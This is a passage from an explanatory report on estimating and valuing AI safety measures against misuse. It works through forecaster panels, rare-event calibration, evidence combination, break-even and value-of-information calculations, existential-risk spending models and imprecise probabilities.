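The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected the forecasts that DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed, also recommends shrinking the average forecast towards realistic benchmarks and giving more weight to people with good records. DellaVigna and Vivalt's findings support this weighting, since people who predicted one study accurately tended to do the same on others. Someone assembling a panel for an AI safety measure could therefore choose members by how well they predicted earlier trials, and give no extra weight to confidence.

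The evidence for training is more mixed. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than other people, but repeat forecasters in general were not. Practice alone apparently does little, and the motivated panel may have been better from the start. Training is most likely to help if forecasters learn the outcome of each question and work out why their forecasts were wrong, as the nudge practitioners could.

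Panels also need questions that are about the measure and resolve within months. For a safeguard against misuse, they could forecast how long testers will take to defeat it, what share of users it will cover after a year, and how much it will slow down novices in the next laboratory trial. For DNA screening, they could forecast what share of realistic test orders suppliers will catch. Each answer is also an input to an estimate of the risk reduction, so scoring the forecasts shows which part of the estimate is weak.

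Forecasters should record their predictions before a trial's results are known. Otherwise a surprising result soon seems obvious, and nobody can tell whether experts would have foreseen it. The Social Science Prediction Platform says that the *Journal of Development Economics* encourages researchers to collect forecasts if it has accepted their study before the results are in. AI developers could do the same when they test their safeguards, and the forecasts would cost very little compared with the tests.

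### From scored questions to rare harms

A good record on such questions is a reason to trust a panel more, but it is only indirect evidence of how well the panel can forecast catastrophes. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas, which good overall calibration can hide.

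Errors in forecasts of rare events are hard to detect. If a forecaster gives each of a thousand independent events a 0.1% chance, about one should happen. If the true chance is 0.3%, there is still a one-in-five chance that one or none will happen, so even a thousand forecasts might not show that the estimates are too low by a factor of three. A good record on events with 20% or 60% chances is even weaker evidence that a forecaster can tell 0.1% from 0.3%.

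A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing what a measure does. Suppose a safeguard cuts a company's annual risk of an incident from 8% to 4%, and half of companies use it. A forecaster who gives every company a 6% chance will be perfectly calibrated overall, even if they can't tell that the safeguard works. Scoring the forecasts separately for companies with and without the safeguard would expose the problem, if companies were assigned it at random.

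The step from the scored question to the harm is the hardest to check. Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 people who had best predicted how novices would perform in the laboratory trial. Their accuracy on the trial was similar, but the middle half of their estimates of the risk that someone would cause an epidemic ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range of more than 70-fold. A panel like this deserves some trust when it estimates how much a safeguard would hinder a novice, but its estimate of how many epidemics that would prevent remains largely untested.

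## Combining the evidence and deciding what to do

Evidence about a safety measure is usually easier to combine one factor at a time, because it can rarely just be averaged. For example, a test can measure how often a safeguard stops people who try to get past it, while an expert may only have a view on what those people would do next.

In the running example, an AI company's safeguard cut a 2% annual risk of a cyber incident costing at least $500 million by 14.4%. The 14.4% was the product of four factors: the share of the risk on the affected route, coverage, the fraction blocked and the fraction not displaced. In practice, an estimator would have to estimate each factor from evidence.

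### From several sources to one range

The estimator can start the estimate of the fraction blocked from how well a similar measure worked against similar attackers. In the Google study that Meyer and colleagues cited, extra login checks stopped all automated attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. Someone who could do $500 million of damage is more like a targeted attacker, so 76% is the better starting point.

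The next step is to adjust for upkeep. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that safeguards vary in effectiveness from one setting to another and that companies often apply them inconsistently. If late updates and wrong settings mean the safeguard works properly only 90% of the time, the starting figure falls to 68%. That figure needs no adjustment for coverage, which is a separate factor in the formula. Figures from the record of whole firms, however, already include patchy roll-out, so multiplying them by coverage would count it twice.

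Now suppose the safeguard defeats persistent testers in 92% of their attempts. The same lapses in upkeep lower this to 83%. If the typical error is 20 percentage points for the starting figure and 10 for the test, the estimator can weight each by one over its squared error:

combined estimate = (68 / 20² + 83 / 10²) / (1 / 20² + 1 / 10²) = 80%

The test gets four times as much weight as the comparison, and the combined figure has a typical error of about 9 points. That error estimate is slightly too low, because the formula is for unrelated errors and both figures rely on the same guess about upkeep.

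If experts read the test report and then also say 83%, their estimate adds little evidence. Treating it as a second independent test would reduce the typical error to below 7 points without any new evidence. Their judgement is more useful for factors that nobody has tested, such as displacement. In the table, each factor varies while the others keep their original values.

| Factor | Original value | Plausible values | Cut in the risk |
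|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction not displaced | 0.4 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 14.4% or 21.6% |
| Share of the risk on the affected route | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 11.5% to 17.3% |
| Fraction blocked | 0.8 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 11.7% to 17.1% |
| Coverage | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.95 | 12.8% to 15.2% |

Setting every factor to its lowest or highest value would make the range too wide, since the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. A quick approximation for the last three factors is to square each one's distance from 14.4%, add the squares and take the square root, which gives a range of about 10% to 18%. If 0.6 of the blocked attacks are not displaced, every figure is 1.5 times as large, and the range is 15% to 28%.

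The estimator could then report that the safeguard would cut the risk by 10% to 18% if 60% of blocked attackers cause the same harm another way, and by 15% to 28% if 40% do. This lets readers see which assumption matters most.

Comparing the result with estimates for larger packages of measures gives a rough check. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed expected pragmatic mitigations by governments and companies everywhere to remove about 43% of the catastrophic risk from weapons and cyberattacks. Although the harm is different, a 28% reduction from one company's filter looks optimistic by comparison.

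### When to average and when to leave a disagreement standing

Averaging makes sense when several sources measure the same thing and differ because of chance or small mistakes, but not when they measure different things. For example, averaging a 92% success rate in a test with a 14.4% cut in the risk gives 53%, which is neither a success rate nor a cut in risk.

The disagreement about displacement is different. One group of experts might think that blocked attackers can switch to a freely downloadable model that is nearly as good, while another thinks those models are too far behind. Averaging their answers gives 50% displacement and an 18% cut, which neither group expects. If the company has to decide today, it needs that average to calculate the expected benefit. But the report should also give each group's estimates, because further research could show which group is right, and that might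 change the decision.

### A safeguard that costs $2 million a year

A 2% annual chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $10 million a year. Cutting that risk by 14.4% saves an expected $1.44 million a year. If the safeguard costs $2 million a year, it costs more than it saves, and it would have to cut the risk by 20% to break even. If displacement is 40% instead of 60%, the safeguard cuts the risk by 21.6% and saves an expected $2.16 million a year, which is more than it costs.

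The $500 million includes everyone's losses. A company that would bear only a tenth of it would value the 14.4% cut at $144,000 and reject the safeguard in either case. A regulator may therefore have reason to require a safeguard that no company would buy.

Suppose the two levels of displacement are equally likely. The expected cut is 18%, worth $1.8 million, so the safeguard still isn't worth buying. But if the company could first learn which level is correct, it would buy the safeguard only if displacement is 40%, which would gain it $160,000 a year. There is a 50% chance of that, so learning the true level is worth $80,000 a year.

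That is the most the company should pay for research on displacement in this example, and a realistic study is worth much less. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, a favourable result raises the expected benefit to only $2.016 million a year, $16,000 more than the safeguard costs. A favourable result is 50% likely, so the study is worth $8,000 a year. Information is worth most when the choice is close. If the safeguard cost $1.8 million a year, perfect knowledge of displacement would be worth $180,000 a year. At $1 million or $3 million, it would be worth nothing, because the company would make the same choice whatever it learned.

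Several companies and regulators could use the same finding, so a shared study may be worthwhile even if no single company would pay for it.

### Break-even analysis

Sometimes nobody can estimate how well a measure works, but its cost is fairly clear. Break-even analysis then asks how well it would have to work. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, give the formula:

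critical risk reduction = annual cost / expected annual loss without the measure

LaTourrette and Willis calculated how much a US rule would have to reduce terrorism losses to cover its cost. The rule made travellers show a passport or similar document at land borders and cost about $360 million a year. Using an insurance model, the expected loss from terrorism was $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how deaths and injuries were valued, so the rule would have to cut losses by 7% to 13%. When LaTourrette and Willis also halved and doubled the risk and used a lower value for casualties, the required reduction ranged from 3.5% to 35%. The insurance model left out indirect losses, government property and victims who were not at work, so the true figure was probably lower.

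A break-even analysis can also start from a single scenario. LaTourrette and Willis calculated that if a nuclear detonation would cost $42 billion on average, a rule costing $425 million a year would have to prevent one every hundred years to break even. The rule could not prevent that many if detonations would otherwise happen less than once a century.

TSA, the US agency responsible for transport security, used the scenario method for a cybersecurity rule it proposed in November 2024. The rule would cost about $308 million a year across railways, public transport and pipelines, including $98 million for freight rail.

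| Loss from one freight-rail incident | Incidents the rule must prevent per year | One every |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.098 | 10 years |
| $10 billion | 0.0098 | 102 years |
| $20 billion | 0.0049 | 204 years |

An industry group had estimated that a complete shutdown of freight rail would cost more than $2 billion a day, so the middle row is roughly a five-day shutdown. TSA calls the numbers in the second column the "required risk reduction", but they are incidents per year, not a share of the existing risk. If a $10 billion incident would otherwise happen once in 200 years, preventing every one of them would cover only about half the cost. TSA concluded that the benefits probably justified the costs. It also pointed out that the rule would probably prevent a mixture of incidents, so no single row has to justify the whole cost. (The table for passenger rail has a misplaced zero, which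 makes one requirement look ten times too easy.)

TSA was following Circular A-4, the White House guidance on regulatory analysis, under which agencies work out how small the unmeasured benefits could be before a rule's costs exceed its benefits. The White House budget office issued a new version in 2023 but rescinded it in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. In the running example, the unmeasured benefits would have to be at least $560,000 a year, the gap between the $2 million cost and the $1.44 million benefit. The safeguard might provide that much by preventing smaller incidents, which the $500 million threshold leaves out.

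Analysts can also solve for the probability of the harm. With a 14.4% cut, the safeguard pays for itself if the annual risk is at least 2.8% instead of 2%. The US Department of Homeland Security's definition of break-even analysis, reprinted in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, includes a hypothetical example in which a policy would have to make an attack a hundred times less likely to be worth its cost. The decision-makers reject the policy because they think a reduction that large is improbable.

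They could do so only because they had some idea of what the policy would achieve. LaTourrette and Willis point out that the break-even figure is what a rule needs to achieve, which may be very different from what it will achieve. A required cut of 20% is useful to the company because it has the ranges of 10% to 18% and 15% to 28% to compare that figure with.

### Which measures to buy first

When several measures address the same harm event, a simple way to compare them is by their cost per percentage point of risk removed. A 14.4% cut in a 2% risk removes 0.288 points, so the safeguard costs $6.9 million per point. Removing one point of risk of a $500 million loss is worth $5 million, so the safeguard is too expensive. With 40% displacement, its cost falls to $4.6 million per point, which is acceptable.

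This comparison fails when the harms differ, because lowering the chance of a pandemic by one percentage point is worth far more than doing the same for a data breach. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends expected harm as the common measure for misuse risks. A funder can then compare the expected harm each measure prevents per dollar.

Measures can also overlap. In this invented example, two filters and a set of identity checks reduce the same $10 million expected loss. The filters catch many of the same attacks, while the identity checks stop different ones.

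| Measures | Cut in the risk | Worth per year | Cost per year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on answers | 30% | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Filter on requests | 25% | $2.5 million | $0.9 million | $1.6 million |
| Identity checks | 15% | $1.5 million | $0.8 million | $0.7 million |
| Both filters | 35% | $3.5 million | $1.9 million | $1.6 million |
| Filter on answers and identity checks | 45% | $4.5 million | $1.8 million | $2.7 million |
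| Filter on requests and identity checks | 40% | $4.0 million | $1.7 million | $2.3 million |
| All three | 50% | $5.0 million | $2.7 million | $2.3 million |

The company should buy the filter on answers, then the identity checks, and nothing else. Once the filter on answers is in place, the identity checks add $1.5 million of benefit for $0.8 million, while the second filter adds only $0.5 million for $0.9 million. The two filters look like the best purchases only when each measure is judged separately.

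Buying the best remaining measure at each step works well when measures overlap, but it can miss measures that work much better together. Suppose the expected loss from a harm is $10 million a year. A filter alone cuts the risk by only 5%, because attackers switch to a downloadable model. Limits on downloadable models alone also cut it by 5%, because attackers switch to the unfiltered service. Together, the two measures cut it by 30%. If each costs $1 million a year, neither is worth buying alone, because it prevents only $0.5 million of expected loss, but the pair prevents $3 million for $2 million. An estimator should therefore also ask experts about any combination that blocks an attacker's main alternatives.

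### When the stakes are very large

If a harm could kill everyone, even a small reduction in its probability can justify very large spending. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than GDP per person.

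The harder question is how much risk the money would remove. Jones, an economist, assumes:

remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, x is the amount spent and α is how effective the spending is. To make α easier to imagine, Jones describes it by the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, the risk of extinction in about ten years is 1%, half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this case.

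| Assumption | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |

When spending is more effective, the best amount to spend is not always higher. In the third row, spending is so effective that society needs to spend less. In the main case, the best amount would fall to zero only if spending were about a third as effective as assumed.

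Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, and the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs but zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low and the spending ineffective. These shares depend on Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP was equally likely to eliminate any share of the removable risk from 0% to 99%, and no program has tested spending near this scale. The 8.1% is also an average of the amounts that would be best if the government knew the true values, so it can differ from the best amount for a government that doesn't know them. The results give strong reason to think that effective spending would be worth a lot, and that some money should go early to finding out how effective it is.

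Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks how an AI company should divide its computing power among serving customers, safety research and making its models more capable. In one scenario, customers lose about two months' worth of service because the company uses some of their computing power for safety research, mostly early on. The probability of catastrophe in this scenario falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

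The relative reduction in probability is 32% in the first case and 44% in the second, although the safety work is about equally effective in both. In each case it roughly halves the total hazard, which is the monthly chance of catastrophe added up over the period. When a probability is high, it falls by a smaller percentage than the hazard does, as in the earlier example with a 60% annual risk. When the risk is this large, an estimator applying a result to a different baseline should therefore carry over the percentage cut in the hazard, not the cut in the probability.

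Gan describes the figures as a scenario built on judgements about risk. Gan also finds that extra computing power for safety helps relatively little if much of the progress on safety would happen without it, which is another example of the baseline problem.

### Refusing to give a single probability

Some analysts think that a single probability is the wrong way to express what we know about AI catastrophes. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) argues that probability suits randomness, such as the roll of a die, but not ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the die's faces. Someone who has seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the three unseen faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the die could have anywhere from one to four stars.

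Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 "Plausibility", 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. An expert can give both by dividing 100% among evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. For the die, the split is 1/6 for, 2/6 against and 3/6 ignorance. A 25% probability of catastrophe might come from an expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or from one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell which expert it came from.

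The same approach can sometimes settle a decision about a measure without an exact probability. In the running example, the expected benefit reaches $2 million only if the probability of the lower level of displacement is at least 78%. Suppose an expert assigns 20% to evidence for the lower level, 30% to evidence for the higher one and 50% to ignorance. The lower level then has a Plausibility of 70%, which counts all of the ignorance toward it. This is still below 78%, so the safeguard's expected benefit falls short of $2 million whatever the exact probability is.

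Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each has independent evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If those percentages instead represent confidence that no catastrophe will occur, the combined Belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. For experts who have all read the same articles, Lohn recommends a third method that works more like an average, because their agreement is not new evidence.

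Lohn accepts that getting such different results from different rules is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability. Lohn recommends still asking experts for probabilities, but also asking how strong the evidence is on each side. For a safety measure, this would at least distinguish an expert who has evidence that it won't work from one who has never seen it tried.

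Another approach uses imprecise probabilities. A person holds a set of probabilities and updates each one when new evidence arrives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains. But the set doesn't always give a clear answer about what to do. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga imagines offering someone two bets in turn. The first loses $10 if an event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but someone whose probabilities for the event range from very low to very high might decline each bet, because each looks bad under some of those probabilities.

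Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Philosophers haven't settled what rule these people should use to make decisions. Bradley, in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, finds the same defect in three recent proposals and concludes that an adequate rule has yet to be found.

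A company still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard. If it cares only about expected cost and benefit, buying means acting as if the chance of the lower level of displacement is at least 78%, and declining means acting as if it is at most 78%. Refusing to state a number doesn't avoid this judgement, and it makes the judgement harder for others to challenge. A reasonable compromise is to report the range, check whether all of it falls on one side of the break-even point, and state a single probability only if it doesn't.

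### Starting small and deciding in advance what would change the estimate

A one-year trial can be worthwhile even if committing to the safeguard for five years isn't. Suppose the company uses the safeguard for one year and learns the true level of displacement by the end. It expects to lose $200,000 in that year, because the safeguard costs $2 million and its expected benefit is $1.8 million. There is a 50% chance that displacement turns out to be 40%, in which case the company keeps the safeguard for four more years and gains $160,000 in each. Otherwise it stops. The expected gain from those later years is $320,000, so the trial has an expected net benefit of $120,000 before discounting. Committing to five years from the start would lose $1 million on average.

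The calculation assumes that the company can stop and that it will learn something. In 2011 RAND held a workshop for US Customs and Border Protection on judging the benefits of rules against terrorism. Participants recommended introducing a rule as an experiment, for example through pilot programmes, interim rules or a phased start. An AI regulator could first require a safeguard at a few randomly chosen companies and set a date for the requirement to lapse unless the results support it.

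Before the trial, the company should write down its estimates and the results that would lead it to stop. Suppose it goes ahead with an estimate of 40% displacement. The last column gives the displacement at which the safeguard would no longer cover its cost if the other three estimates were right.

| Estimate | How to check it | Stop or revise if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard sees 90% of relevant attempts | Monthly count of traffic that bypasses it, including old versions | 83% |
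| It blocks 80% of those | New testers every three months and after each new model | 74% |
| 60% of blocked attacks never happen elsewhere | Investigations of what blocked users did next, and tests of rival models | 56% |
| Half of the risk comes through the service | Yearly review of major incidents and near misses | 46% |

Each estimate is only slightly above its limit, so the safeguard could fail if several turn out a little lower, even if none falls below its own limit. The company should therefore multiply all the estimates together again at each review. It should not count a year without a $500 million incident as a success, because such a year is very likely with or without the safeguard.
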